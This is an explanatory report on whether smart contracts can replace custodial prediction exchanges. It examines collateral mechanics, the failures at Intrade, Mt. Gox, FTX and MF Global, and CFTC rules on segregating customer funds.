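# Can smart contracts replace prediction exchanges whose operators can take the money?

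## What a prediction exchange does with its traders' money

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The contracts cover elections, court rulings, sports results and the price of bitcoin. Traders will pay more for a contract if its event is more likely, so observers read the price of a one-dollar contract as a probability. Two of the best-known venues are Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily volume on such platforms at times exceeds $1 billion.

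Somebody has to hold traders' stakes until the outcome of a bet is known. On Kalshi, the company that runs the market takes customers' deposits and records their trades in its own ledger. On Polymarket, traders keep control of their funds, and programs on the blockchain carry out the trades. *Ghost-Filled Orders* (Chen, Long and Su, 2026) calls these two designs custodial and non-custodial. The case for the non-custodial design draws on past failures. Intrade, a popular Irish exchange, closed in 2013 with a notice about possible "financial irregularities" (quoted in Sethi's *A Prediction Market Mystery*), and the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox collapsed a year later with its customers' money missing.

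### One dollar, two possible owners

Suppose a market asks whether a city's mayor will win re-election. Ana offers $0.62 for a Yes share, which pays $1 if the mayor wins and nothing otherwise. Ben offers $0.38 for a No share, which pays $1 if the mayor loses and nothing otherwise. The two offers add up to $1, so the exchange can accept both. It gives Ana and Ben their shares and holds the dollar until after the election, when one of them collects all of it. Ana ends up 38 cents ahead or 62 cents behind, and Ben's result is the reverse. Kalshi's contracts have this form, and the data behind *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) include 64.7 million trades in them.

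If Ana thinks the mayor's chance is *p*, a Yes share is worth *p* dollars to her on average. Paying $0.62 makes sense for her only if *p* is above 62%, and Ben's purchase makes sense only if he thinks the chance is below that. A trade at $0.62 therefore falls between two estimates that people have backed with money. Reading the price as a probability is a little imprecise, because a share has two prices at any moment, the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, and these can be far apart when few people trade.

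The dollar in the middle is the collateral, the money that guarantees the payout. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) state the rule that the pool must always hold at least as much as the market could owe under any outcome. Write *Y* and *N* for the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding. The market owes *Y* dollars if the mayor wins and *N* dollars if the mayor loses, so the pool must hold at least the larger of the two. When the exchange creates shares in pairs, *Y* equals *N*, and selling a pair at *p* and 1 − *p* brings in one dollar whatever the price. After 10,000 pairs, the pool holds $10,000 and the market owes $10,000, whoever wins. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark write that "the operator is riskless" for trades of this kind.

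Later trading does not change the balance. If Ana sells her Yes share to Carla for $0.70, Carla pays Ana and the pool stays the same. One Yes share and one No share make a complete set, which is worth a dollar under either outcome, and many markets will buy it back for a dollar before the event. Polymarket also lets a trader deposit a dollar of collateral, receive one share of each kind and sell the one she does not want.

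In one variant, the market's creator can also lose money. *Augur* (Peterson and Krug, 2015), an early design for a blockchain market, has a program quote prices to all traders, so the first trader need not wait for a second. The program can lose at most *ℓ* log *k*, where *k* is the number of possible outcomes and *ℓ* is an amount the creator chooses. With *ℓ* at 40 bitcoin and two outcomes, the maximum loss is about 27.7 bitcoin. The creator pays this in before trading opens, so the pool still covers every payout.

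A bookmaker, unlike a prediction exchange, quotes odds and promises to pay, and it may have to use its own money when a long shot wins. Rahman and colleagues mention US bookmakers who allegedly refused such payouts by abusing a law that protects them from obvious pricing errors. A prediction exchange has no comparable motive to refuse payouts, because the winner's profit comes from the loser's stake.

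An honest, fully collateralised exchange therefore cannot lose its customers' money through the result of its market on the mayor. If its accounts hold $7,000 while its ledger shows $10,000 owing to customers, then somebody took, spent, lent or mislaid $3,000, or the bank that held it failed. But full collateral also leaves the money sitting idle, often for months, because the operator has no business use for it. On a custodial exchange, customers cannot see for themselves whether it is still there.

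### Four jobs and the power that goes with each

*On Decentralizing Prediction Markets and Order Books* (2014), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists what a central operator does. It holds all the funds and shares, picks the questions, matches buyers with sellers and decides the correct outcome. Picking the questions gives the operator no power over money that traders have already staked, but the other three jobs do, and so does a fourth, paying the winners. On a custodial exchange one company usually does all four, which makes it easy to overlook how different these powers are.

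Of the things an exchange does with its traders' money, holding it is the most dangerous. When Ana sends $500 to a custodial exchange, the dollars go into an account that the exchange controls, and her screen shows a balance of $500. That balance is an entry in the operator's ledger, in effect an IOU. The operator can wire the $500 elsewhere, and her screen will still show the same balance. The operator can do this with every dollar on deposit, including money not yet bet, and customers may not learn that their money was misused until withdrawals stop.

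An operator that matches orders decides who trades with whom and in what sequence. The Princeton CITP group worried that it could block or reorder offers to favour its own trades. Say Ana will pay up to $0.62 for a Yes share while someone else offers one at $0.60. An operator that sees both can buy at $0.60 and resell to Ana at $0.62. That costs her two cents a share, though she never pays more than $0.62 as long as the exchange honours her limit. The operator can also ignore her sell orders, which leaves her stuck in the position until the event. Both abuses cost traders money, but neither lets the operator take the pooled funds.

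Someone must also decide which outcome occurred, a step called resolution. Whoever decides cannot take the pool out of the market but can choose who receives it, which may be about as bad for the traders who lose their money. Liu and colleagues, who call this step settlement, describe an attack on it. Once the mayor has visibly lost, Yes shares trade near zero. An attacker buys 100,000 of them at two cents each, for $2,000, and then gets the market to declare that the mayor won. The shares now pay $100,000, which comes from the people who were right. Kalshi decides outcomes itself. For many of its questions, Polymarket relies on UMA, an outside service in which anyone may propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and holders of UMA's token vote if someone disputes it.

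Because the operator pays traders, it can also delay or refuse a payment or lock a trader out of her account. An operator that still holds all the traders' money gains nothing by doing this, but one that has spent some of it has a strong reason to stall, because each withdrawal brings the discovery of the shortfall closer.

### What a smart contract changes

A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what. The computers that keep it agree on the order of new entries, so no one company can rewrite it alone. A wallet is an account on that ledger. Each wallet has a private key, a long secret number used to sign its payments, and the network rejects any payment without that signature. Anyone who knows the key can spend the money, and an owner who loses the key may lose access for good. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them only under the rules in its code.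 The Ethereum white paper (2014) described a blockchain on which anyone could write such programs.

The last component is the stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar. Peterson and Krug noted that two people who bet bitcoin on an event a year away are also betting on the price of bitcoin. To avoid this, they proposed a coin whose supply would grow whenever its price rose above a dollar. Polymarket now takes its collateral in pUSD, a token backed by the stablecoin USDC.

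With these parts, Ana and Ben can make their bet without a stakeholder. Both sign their orders. A contract takes 62 cents in stablecoin from Ana's wallet and 38 cents from Ben's, and gives each of them a token for their side. After resolution, the holder of the winning token exchanges it for the dollar. The operator cannot take the pool if the code contains no instruction that sends it to the operator. Outsiders can also compare the pool with the number of tokens outstanding, which customers of a custodial exchange cannot do from the balances on their screens.

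Custody is the ability to move someone's money without that person's further consent. A company that could transfer its customers' deposits has custody of them even if the law forbids the transfer. Ana agreed in advance that the contract would pay Ben if the mayor lost, so a payment under that rule has her consent. Someone who could rewrite the rule after she had staked her money would have custody, even if that person never held the money.

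Other labels are less reliable guides. Rahman and colleagues count a market as decentralised if anyone can take part in at least one of its operations without permission, and a market could meet that definition while a company held all the money. The label "Bitcoin-based" is also unreliable. The Princeton CITP group observed in 2014 that many markets described that way had a central operator and only used bitcoin as their currency.

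### Where the proposal came from

Paul Sztorc, then a statistician at Yale's economics department, published his Truthcoin design in 2014. In an introduction quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *The Truth Behind Truthcoin*, he complained that traders own only a "paper claim to money held by the PM administrator" (PM for prediction market), and that administrators had lost funds or gone out of business. His summary of *Truthcoin* lists keeping funds safe first among the things for which users of the existing bitcoin markets had to trust an operator. Yet Intrade's closure inspired his design, and he told the magazine that it resembled the closures of e-gold and the Liberty Dollar, two private currencies that US authorities had shut down. The 2015 Augur paper, by Peterson and Krug, puts more weight on the threat from governments. They do ask who could be trusted to keep everyone's ledger, and they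 quote the proverb "Opportunity makes the thief". But they call it a larger issue that trusted entities are "single points of failure" for governments to attack, and they blame Intrade's end on the CFTC without mentioning missing customer money. Version 2.0 of *Augur*, for a system that Rahman and colleagues date to 2019, makes the argument from theft directly: traders on a central market must trust its operator "to not steal funds", whereas Augur's developers cannot spend what the contracts hold. The founding papers therefore give weaker support than one might expect to the view that contracts were a response to embezzlement, since Sztorc, Peterson and Krug wanted to prevent closure at least as much as theft.

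### The claim as an argument

The case for replacing custodial exchanges with contracts needs four premises:

1. Traders lost money because operators held it.
2. A contract can hold the money so that no operator can take it.
3. Designers can arrange matching, resolution and access to accounts without giving anyone an equal power.
4. Traders will then use such markets, and the prices will forecast at least as well.

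An operator must hold money to embezzle it, but that alone does not show that past losses happened because operators held traders' money. Banks and brokers hold money too, mostly without incident. If separate accounts and outside audits would have prevented the losses, then the losses happened because those checks were missing, and a smart contract is one remedy among several.

Whether a smart contract can keep traders' money from every operator depends on its code and keys, and people can check this for each market by finding out who can change or halt the program. The collateral also has to keep its value. If it is held in stablecoins that become worthless, winners receive nothing of value even if the contract works perfectly.

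The demand that nobody gain an equal power is harder to meet. A power is equal to the old operator's if its abuse can cost traders as much, and the clearest example is the power to decide how a market resolves. Sztorc (2015) argued in *Truthcoin Peer-to-Peer Oracle System and Prediction Marketplace* that smart contracts lose their main benefits if a trusted third party must inform them of the facts. He proposed a vote among holders of a special coin, but according to *From Reality Keys to Oraclize* (2023), a history of such schemes, anyone who obtained 51% of the voting body could break the system. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to present designs in which the token holders' vote is final, because no independent check remains once someone controls the vote. That person then has the operator's old power to misdirect the pool. Access to accounts raises a similar worry, because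 a thief who learns Ana's private key can take her money, as a dishonest operator could have taken everyone's.

The premise about use and forecasts differs from the other three, which could all be true of a market where hardly anyone trades. The price in such a market would carry little information, however safe the stakes. Safety for traders also does not guarantee accuracy by itself. Rahman and colleagues still list as an open research question whether a market's accuracy correlates meaningfully with its design.

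## Embezzlement, shortfall and theft at custodial exchanges

The case for smart contracts starts from the premise that traders lost money because operators held it. Its usual examples are Intrade and the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, but the record only partly supports the common claim that their operators took customers' money. The man who received the suspicious payments at Intrade died before anyone asked him about them, and most of the evidence at Mt. Gox points to thieves from outside the company. The clearest case of an operator misusing deposits is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022, eight years after Sztorc published his Truthcoin design.

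Money can leave an exchange in several ways that look the same on a customer's screen. Suppose again that an exchange holds $7,000 against the $10,000 it owes. Its chief executive may have moved the missing $3,000 to a private account and meant to keep it, which is embezzlement. The firm may have had a bad year and paid wages out of deposits, expecting to replace the money later. Or a hacker may have stolen it. Frozen withdrawals are a separate problem, because an exchange can stop paying out, on a regulator's orders or by its own decision, while it still holds all the money it owes.

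Embezzlement usually depends on intent, which bank records rarely establish. The cause of a shortfall also affects which remedy would have worked. An auditor who compares bank balances with the customer ledger every month would notice wages paid from deposits, but a hacker can empty an account between two audits. If the operator cannot withdraw from the contract that holds deposits, executives cannot transfer the money to themselves and the company cannot pay wages with it. The company's servers also no longer hold keys to everyone's money.

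### Intrade

New York commodity traders started Intrade in 1999 as a sports exchange and based it in Dublin because European gambling laws were looser than American ones. John Delaney, an accountant, joined in 2000 as vice president of finance, according to O'Keefe's *The mysterious life and death of Intrade's CEO* (2013). He became chief executive after the company lost $9 million in 2001 and 2002, but it kept losing money. A 2006 US law made it hard for Americans to bet on sports online with credit cards, and in 2010 Delaney moved the office into cramped quarters. One board member admired his ability to run things on very little money.

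Intrade told its members that it kept their funds apart from its own, in "segregated accounts with banks in Ireland". It also promised to freeze enough of each trader's balance to cover the worst possible loss. The economist Rajiv Sethi, who quoted these promises the day after the exchange closed, pointed out that nothing ensured the company would keep them. A few months earlier he had worried that Irish banks might fail, and had thought it less likely that Intrade would mix customers' money with its own or embezzle it. After the closure he called this perhaps too optimistic, especially given the collapse of MF Global, a futures broker that failed in 2011 with customer money missing.

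In November 2012 the CFTC (2012) sued Intrade and its parent, Trade Exchange Network, for offering Americans options that could legally trade only on a registered exchange. It alleged that they did this from September 2007 to June 2012, filed false certifications, and violated an order that the parent had accepted in 2005 over similar conduct. None of the charges concerned the safety of customers' deposits. GBH reported that within hours Intrade told US residents to begin closing their accounts. It gave them until 31 December to withdraw their money.

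Pacific Standard's *Death at the Summit* puts American customers at 75 percent of users, though the 2005 order had put them at up to 40 percent. Vice's *How the U.S. Killed Intrade, the Stock Market for Anything* gives the effect on trading. Members made 52,166 trades in 363,517 shares between New Year and the closure on 10 March 2013, against more than a million trades in 23.8 million shares in all of 2012. Trades per day fell by nearly three quarters and shares per day by more than nine tenths. Some of that fall would have come anyway, since 2012 was a presidential election year.

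Intrade's auditors flagged $2.6 million in "insufficiently documented payments" to Delaney in 2010 and 2011, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Blackman (2013), *More On InTrade Shutdown*. O'Keefe puts the payments to accounts that Delaney controlled at more than $2 million. The figures probably differ because only the higher one includes a payment to an unnamed third party. According to The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million*, the filed accounts show that Intrade paid Delaney €1.07 million, and that its parent paid him another €612,283 and the third party €265,483. At about $1.36 to the euro, roughly the average for those two years, the payments total $2.3 million without the third party and $2.65 million with it.

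On 10 March 2013 Intrade stopped trading and closed every open contract at what it called fair market value, which turned unsettled bets into cash balances. One of its busiest markets at the time was on who would succeed Pope Benedict XVI. The cardinals chose Francis three days later, but anyone who had bought his contract cheaply had been credited only with its low price at closure, not the full payout. Members could not withdraw their balances either, because the company froze all payments while it investigated.

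In April, Ronald Bernstein put Intrade's shortfall at $700,000. Bernstein, the company's first chief executive, had returned as a director the previous November. CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013) reports that he warned the company would very likely go into liquidation if it could not fix this quickly. He asked members with more than $1,000 in their accounts for "forbearance". According to the Irish Times, this meant accepting half of their money at once and a promise of the rest later. If enough of them refused by 16 April, the company would have to be wound up. He also said that Intrade would pursue two parties for a total of more than $3.5 million.

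The $700,000 shortfall is a better measure of the harm to Intrade's customers than the $2.6 million in payments to its chief executive, Delaney. A company can pay its chief executive foolishly, or even dishonestly, out of its own funds, and its customers lose nothing as long as their deposits are kept separate. If the payments to Delaney caused the shortfall, Intrade's own money covered most of them and customers' money covered the rest, which was possible only because Intrade had broken its promise to keep the two separate.

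The timing is also consistent with a shortfall that had existed for some time. Delaney died in May 2011, and the exchange ran for nearly two more years, through a record-setting election, without members noticing a problem. Intrade held $5.7 million of members' funds at the end of 2011. If $700,000 of that was already missing, the shortfall was about 12 percent. If departing Americans then withdrew $3 million in full, the same $700,000 would be 26 percent of what the exchange owed everyone else. Members who leave early get all their money and those who stay bear the loss, so a mass withdrawal can bring down an exchange that had been operating with a shortfall. Vice offered another explanation, which it labelled pure speculation and which is compatible with an earlier shortfall: Intrade lost its revenue along with its American customers and paid its bills from the remaining balances.

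Delaney may have embezzled the money, but the evidence does not prove it. The sums were large for so small a company, and he faced little supervision. His father sat on the board, and his brother took over the seat when their father died. In 2010 Delaney called off a joint venture with the Minneapolis Grain Exchange. John McNamara, one of the founders, first thought Delaney did not want to give up control, but after the missing money was discovered, he thought it helped explain the decision. Friends and business partners remembered Delaney as honest. The accounts list the payments as debts owed to the company, which is how a bookkeeper would record either a loan or a theft. Some of the money could have been back pay or repayment of expenses he had covered himself, which is hard to rule out because the paperwork is missing. Delaney died near the summit of Mount Everest and never gave his account.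 Intrade sued his widow, whose lawyer declined to comment.

Intrade's members seem to have fared better than its closure suggested. *Updates from Intrade* (Blackman, 2013) reports that in November 2013 the company announced it would repay all the money members had agreed to leave with it, restoring it to their accounts by the 18th of that month. In effect, they had lent the company money for seven months without interest. Intrade never reopened. Wikipedia's *Intrade* records that in August 2014 the company announced plans to close all accounts and refund what was left by the end of the year. The evidence for full repayment is the company's own announcements. The US case ended later and did not concern the missing deposits. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018), a judge imposed a $3 million penalty, and the companies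 had separately given up almost $250,000 in gains from illegal trading, which went to US customers.

Online poker had a much larger shortfall in the same years. A poker site resembles a prediction exchange in that players bet against each other while the site holds the stakes. US prosecutors alleged in 2011 that Full Tilt Poker owed its players about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank, after paying its owners some $440 million over four years. They also alleged that the company had deceived players into believing that it protected their money in separate accounts, as Intrade had also promised. But according to Gambling and the Law, the law of Alderney, the Channel Island that licensed Full Tilt, apparently allowed the company to mix players' money with its own, and the fine print of its terms appears to have warned players of this. Gambling and the Law insists that insiders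 should never have touched the money, but adds that a company can lose customers' deposits through incompetence without committing a crime. Players got their money back only after a rival, PokerStars, took over Full Tilt's assets in a 2012 settlement with the US government.

### Mt. Gox

Mt. Gox was a Tokyo bitcoin exchange, not a prediction market, but like Intrade it held its customers' money. It filed for bankruptcy protection in early 2014 and disclosed that it had lost 850,000 bitcoins, worth about $500 million at the time. Its chief executive, Mark Karpelès, later found about 200,000 of them in an old wallet.

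According to Gerard, in *Kim Nilsson of WizSec*, 80,000 bitcoins were already missing from Mt. Gox when Karpelès bought the exchange from Jed McCaleb in 2011. This was probably the loss that the security researchers of WizSec (2020) traced to a break-in that March. The coins left the exchange's hot wallet, a wallet whose keys are kept on an online server for daily payments. The theft stands out among the ordinary deposits and withdrawals around it. Karpelès identified the same transaction when he looked into the loss in 2011, and the company found while responding to the hack that intruders had taken control of the server and wiped its logs.

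The much larger loss came afterwards, and volunteers had to reconstruct it. In *The missing MtGox bitcoins*, Nilsson (2015) compared what the exchange should have held with what it did hold. He calculated the first figure from deposits and withdrawals in company data leaked in 2014. These records began too late to give a total, so he started from the 424,242.42424242 bitcoins that Karpelès had moved in a single transaction in 2011 to show that the exchange had them. For the second figure, Nilsson needed the exchange's addresses on the blockchain. The bankruptcy trustee would not release a list, so he matched the leaked records with public transactions, grouped addresses whose coins had been spent together, and filled gaps with help from insiders. He identified more than two million addresses.

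Mt. Gox's bitcoin holdings began to fall short of what it should have held in August 2011. By the end of that year the gap was several hundred thousand bitcoins, and by the middle of 2013 the exchange had almost no spendable coins. When it collapsed, it should have held about 950,000. Nilsson subtracted the 200,000 found in an old wallet and up to 100,000 that may have belonged to the company itself, which left about 650,000 missing. Most logged deposits matched real transactions on the blockchain, so he could rule out large-scale fake deposits. The missing coins had therefore been deposited and then left the exchange without a recorded withdrawal.

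In 2015 it was still unclear who had taken the coins missing from Mt. Gox. Nilsson saw a repeated pattern in which a few hundred coins at a time went to a fresh address, merged with others, and then reached various exchanges, including Mt. Gox itself. He read this as deliberate theft, though either an employee or a hacker could have done it. He could trace about 300,000 coins this way, and a looser search found 800,000. He had no firm explanation for how anyone had reached the coins in cold storage, since Mt. Gox printed those keys on paper and locked them away. He guessed that staff had kept scanning the paper wallets to refill a hot wallet that was losing coins, and had mistaken the losses for heavy customer withdrawals.

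Two years later WizSec's *Breaking open the MtGox case, part 1* (2017) described a mechanism for the theft. In September 2011 someone copied the file that held the hot wallet's private keys. The copy let the thief take the coins that were there at the time and any that later arrived at the same addresses. Wallet files of that era also stored the next hundred keys in advance, so the copy and the original would produce the same new addresses for a while. The thief regularly took whatever had built up, and had taken about 630,000 bitcoins by mid-2013. Because of the shared addresses, Mt. Gox's software mistook some of the thief's transfers for customer deposits and credited customers with about 40,000 bitcoins they had never sent. Most of those customers quickly withdrew the money.

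In 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice published *Russian Nationals Charged With Hacking One Cryptocurrency Exchange And Illicitly Operating Another*, accusing Alexey Bilyuchenko and Aleksandr Verner of breaking into Mt. Gox's server around September 2011 and, with others, taking at least 647,000 bitcoins. Prosecutors say they sold some of the bitcoins through a New York bitcoin broker, which sent more than $6.6 million to their overseas accounts under a sham advertising contract. Neither man has been tried on these charges. The charges closely match WizSec's findings on the date and amount, though the two accounts are not fully independent, because WizSec had been sharing its findings with law enforcement for years. Even so, the copied file, the blockchain trail and the indictments together make a strong case for an outside theft.

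The Tokyo court that sentenced Mark Karpelès in March 2019 was not trying him for the disappearance of Mt. Gox's bitcoins, though many people remember him as the man who stole them. Prosecutors accused him of embezzling 341 million yen (about $3 million) of customers' money, less than one percent of what the missing bitcoins had been worth. The court acquitted him of embezzlement and breach of trust but convicted him of falsifying electronic records, as CoinDesk's *Mt. Gox’s Mark Karpeles Found Guilty Over Data Manipulation in Tokyo Court* (2019) reports. He received a suspended sentence of two and a half years; prosecutors had asked for ten.

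The court's reasoning on embezzlement is also relevant to Intrade. The court found that Karpelès had sometimes mixed his personal finances with the exchange's. But it cited an expert opinion that owners of small and medium-sized firms often borrow from them without proper accounting, and it assumed that he had meant to return the money. An Irish court might have judged Delaney's payments more harshly, or the same way. Customers lose the money whether an owner steals it or borrows it and fails to repay it.

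According to Bloomberg's *Former Mt. Gox CEO Mark Karpeles Gets Suspended Jail Term*, the court found that Karpelès had altered records in part to mask the loss to hackers. Customers therefore kept sending money to an exchange that, by Nilsson's estimate, had been insolvent since at least 2012. Early customers could still withdraw in full, partly with coins that later customers had deposited. During 2013, an automated trading account that researchers nicknamed Willy bought large amounts of bitcoin on Mt. Gox. Nilsson thinks that these purchases turned a shortage of bitcoins into a shortage of cash. The account started trading too late to have caused the main loss.

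Custody mattered at Mt. Gox, though in a different way from the embezzlement story. The company held the keys to every customer's coins, so one copied file exposed them all, and because its ledger was private, it could keep showing full balances for years. If customers had kept the coins in their own wallets, a thief would have had to steal from each of them separately.

Twelve years later, Mt. Gox's repayments are still unfinished. The trustee had sold about 60,000 bitcoins and still held 142,000 in September 2023, along with 143,000 units of Bitcoin Cash, a currency that split off from bitcoin in 2017, and 69 billion yen, according to BeInCrypto. By March 2025, more than 19,500 creditors had received bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash. EconoTimes' *Mt. Gox Pushes Creditor Repayment Deadline to Oct. 31, 2027* reports that in October 2026 the trustee extended the deadline for three categories of payment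 by a year, with the court's approval.

How much the creditors lost depends on whether the loss is measured in bitcoins or dollars. The 142,000 bitcoins are about a sixth of the 850,000 that the exchange reported lost, so customers who had wanted bitcoins lost most of them. But at the March 2019 price of just under $4,000 per bitcoin, the 142,000 were worth over $550 million, more than the entire loss at 2014 prices. A customer who had thought of the deposit as dollars could therefore end up ahead, though after a decade without access to it.

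### FTX

FTX fits the premise far better than the two older cases. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the exchange and also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was supposed to be one customer among many. Customers' money reached Alameda by two routes. In the early years, when FTX lacked a bank account, customers wired dollar deposits to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX added the amounts to their balances, but much of the cash stayed with Alameda. The second route was an exemption in the exchange's software. FTX automatically sold an ordinary trader's position when losses used up the collateral. Its programmers exempted Alameda from this rule and let its balance go below zero, with a credit limit that eventually reached $65 billion. Alameda could therefore withdraw money it had never put in, which came from other customers' deposits.

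Alameda used FTX customers' money for its own trades and for investments in other companies, and used more of it to repay lenders who called in their loans in mid-2022. In November a news report on Alameda's balance sheet led customers to rush to withdraw their money. FTX paid out withdrawals for a few days, stopped, and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried argued that he had believed Alameda was borrowing legitimately and could pay the money back. A similar argument had helped Karpelès in Tokyo, but a New York jury rejected Bankman-Fried's and convicted him in November 2023, mainly of wire fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 25 years the following March. His conduct also fits the ordinary meaning of embezzlement, which is taking money held for others.

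FTX ran a small prediction market. In 2020 it listed a contract on Donald Trump's re-election, which worked like Ana's share in the mayor. The contract settled long before FTX collapsed, so the fraud did not change who won it. But FTX did not keep election bets in a separate pool. Anyone who had left winnings on the exchange, or still had a stake in an open contract in November 2022, had a claim on the same missing money as everyone else. Full collateral on paper did not protect them, because the dollars behind it were in an account the operator could lend from.

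In October 2024 a court approved a plan that promises the great majority of customers about 118 percent of their balances, and payments started in early 2025. The estate could afford this partly because some of Alameda's investments had risen in value. The plan values each claim at prices on the day of the bankruptcy, near the bottom of the market, so a customer who had held one bitcoin, then worth under $17,000, received only enough to buy a fraction of a bitcoin when the payments came.

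### How often exchanges closed

Famous failures don't show how common failure is. Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin tried to measure this in *Beware the Middleman* (2013), a study of 40 exchanges that converted bitcoin into ordinary currency. Eighteen of them, or 45 percent, had already closed. Moore and Christin found evidence of what happened to customers' balances at eleven of the closed exchanges. Six said they had repaid their customers and five had not, so even in this young and barely regulated business, customers did not always lose money when an exchange closed.

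With Janos Szurdi, the same researchers repeated the study in 2018 with a larger sample of 80 exchanges that opened between 2010 and 2015. By then 38 (48 percent) had closed. Both studies used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how a feature of an exchange raises or lowers its risk of closing at any given age. The model can include exchanges that are still open, even though their final lifespans are unknown. Exchanges with more trading were less likely to close but more likely to suffer a security breach, presumably because there was more to steal. Mt. Gox was a busy exchange that suffered a breach, although for a while it seemed likely to survive.

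These figures come from the early years of one industry and are a poor guide to the risk at a regulated exchange in 2026. The samples did not consist of prediction markets, which were too few to support a rate. The figures also count every kind of closure, from owners who lost interest and repaid everyone to thefts that emptied the accounts, so nearly half is much too high as a base rate for embezzlement. It is closer to the chance that a trader who picked one of these early exchanges at random would at some point have had to withdraw their money, and would have learned only then whether it was there.

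## Safer ways for an operator to hold the money

The early bitcoin exchanges had almost no supervision, and nobody enforced Intrade's promise to keep its members' money apart from its own, so a smart contract can easily look good by comparison. In the United States, however, event exchanges now answer to a regulator with rules on where customers' dollars are held and who gets them if the firm fails. How much a smart contract adds depends largely on how well those rules work.

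### A separate company for the money

When Ana buys her Yes share on Kalshi, she deals with two companies. One runs the exchange, which matches her order with Ben's. The other, a clearing house, holds the stakes. Ana and Ben each have a contract with the clearing house, so neither depends on the other to pay. Under Kalshi's exchange rulebook, the exchange can designate any clearing house registered with the CFTC, and has chosen its sister company, Kalshi Klear.

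Common ownership weakens this separation. At FTX, too, the firm that misused the deposits was a sister company of the exchange. In July 2026 the CFTC proposed rules on such ties. According to Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking on Affiliations* (2026), the agency said it had seen more of them among exchanges, clearing houses, brokers and market makers.

The main US protections for traders' money developed around brokers. A futures broker must keep customers' money in accounts separate from its own, which is called segregation. Each account's name must show that the money belongs to customers, and the bank must acknowledge this in writing. The broker must also calculate every day what it owes customers and what it holds for them, and it may put their money only into certain investments. A clearing house has similar duties for customers' money that it receives through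 a broker.

Ana has no broker. Her account is directly with the clearing house, which legally makes her a "clearing member". The CFTC's *Protection of Clearing Member Funds Held by Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2024) explains that the broker regime does not cover her. When the CFTC wrote its rules, nearly all clearing members were brokers. For members' own money, the rules require a clearing house only to minimise the risk of loss or delay and to choose investments with minimal risk. The proposal would have added named accounts, letters from the banks and a daily comparison between what the clearing house owes its members and what it holds for them.

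That gap was still open in December 2025, when CFTC staff asked for public comment on direct clearing by retail traders. On 3 December 2026 the Commission proposed rules. According to Cryptured's *CFTC proposes rules for direct retail derivatives clearing* (2026), a clearing house would need enough money to cover the largest possible loss on every position that a trader clears directly. It could not lend to those traders or use one member's deposit to cover another's losses. Ana would have to place her trades through a broker, but the clearing house or its bank would still hold her money. Until such rules take effect, the CFTC regulates direct clearing through each clearing house's registration order. Ana's protection at Kalshi therefore depends on Kalshi Klear's registration order and its rulebook, which covers deposits, withdrawals and reconciliation.

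Bankruptcy law protects direct members of a clearing house. If the clearing house fails, the trustee who winds it up must pay members from the money it held for them, in proportion to their claims and ahead of most other creditors. If Kalshi Klear owed its members $10,000 and had $7,000 in their accounts, each member would receive 70 cents on the dollar, and its landlord would receive nothing from those accounts. But this priority covers only money that is recognisably the members', which is why the CFTC cares so much about account names and letters from banks. The law also treats all members as one class, so Ana would share the loss with any broker that traded there for itself.

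The CFTC also requires a clearing house to have enough resources of its own to cover a year's operating costs. This addresses one suspected cause of Intrade's shortfall, the use of members' balances to pay the company's bills. These resources would not replace stolen deposits, which could be many times a year's costs.

Much of the CFTC's other work on prediction markets in 2026 has little bearing on custody. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the June proposal concerns the kinds of event contract that exchanges may list. A final rule in November moved event contracts to the reporting regime for futures from 29 January 2027. It also requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Regulators will know more about who is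 trading, which may help them catch insiders, but trade reports do not show whether an exchange still holds its customers' money.

The CFTC's March call for comment could matter more. According to PolicyRisk's *CFTC Seeks Ideas on Regulating Bets in Prediction Markets Nationwide* (2026), it asked whether prediction markets should be able to offer trading on margin, in which a trader puts down only part of the possible loss. If Ana could buy her 62-cent share with 20 cents and the mayor lost, she would owe another 42 cents. If she did not pay, someone else would have to cover the debt, and even an honest exchange could then lose customers' money on an election result. The December proposal would rule out margin for traders who clear directly, though a clearing house could still accept margined positions from brokers.

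FTX's collapse offers some evidence that supervised custody can protect customers' money from a dishonest owner. In 2021 FTX bought LedgerX, a CFTC-registered clearing house that accepted individuals as members and cleared Kalshi's trades at the time. When FTX went bankrupt, LedgerX was not part of the filing, and all its customers' money was still there. The CFTC's chairman credited the requirement to keep that money separate. This is only one case, and LedgerX was small next to FTX, but the FTX group was desperate for cash and did not get the money.

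### MF Global

Supervised segregation has also failed. The worst case was MF Global, a futures broker much larger than any prediction exchange of its time. It was supervised by the CFTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and CME Group, the exchange company that audited it. Its parent filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011 after what InvestmentNews' *MF Global starts final repayments of 100% of customer claims* describes as a losing $6.3 billion bet on the bonds of heavily indebted European countries.

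Brokers usually keep some of their own money in the segregated accounts as a cushion, and they may withdraw it. MF Global first used this cushion to pay for its daily business. As its lenders pulled back, it took far larger amounts, apparently assuming it would return them by the end of the day, according to the trustee's findings in Agri-Pulse's *MF Global trustee hopes dim for full retrieval of lost funds*. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects the customers of failed stockbrokers, reported that the trustee, James Giddens, dated the start of the shortfall to Wednesday 26 October (SIPC, 2012). The shortfall grew until the bankruptcy the following Monday.

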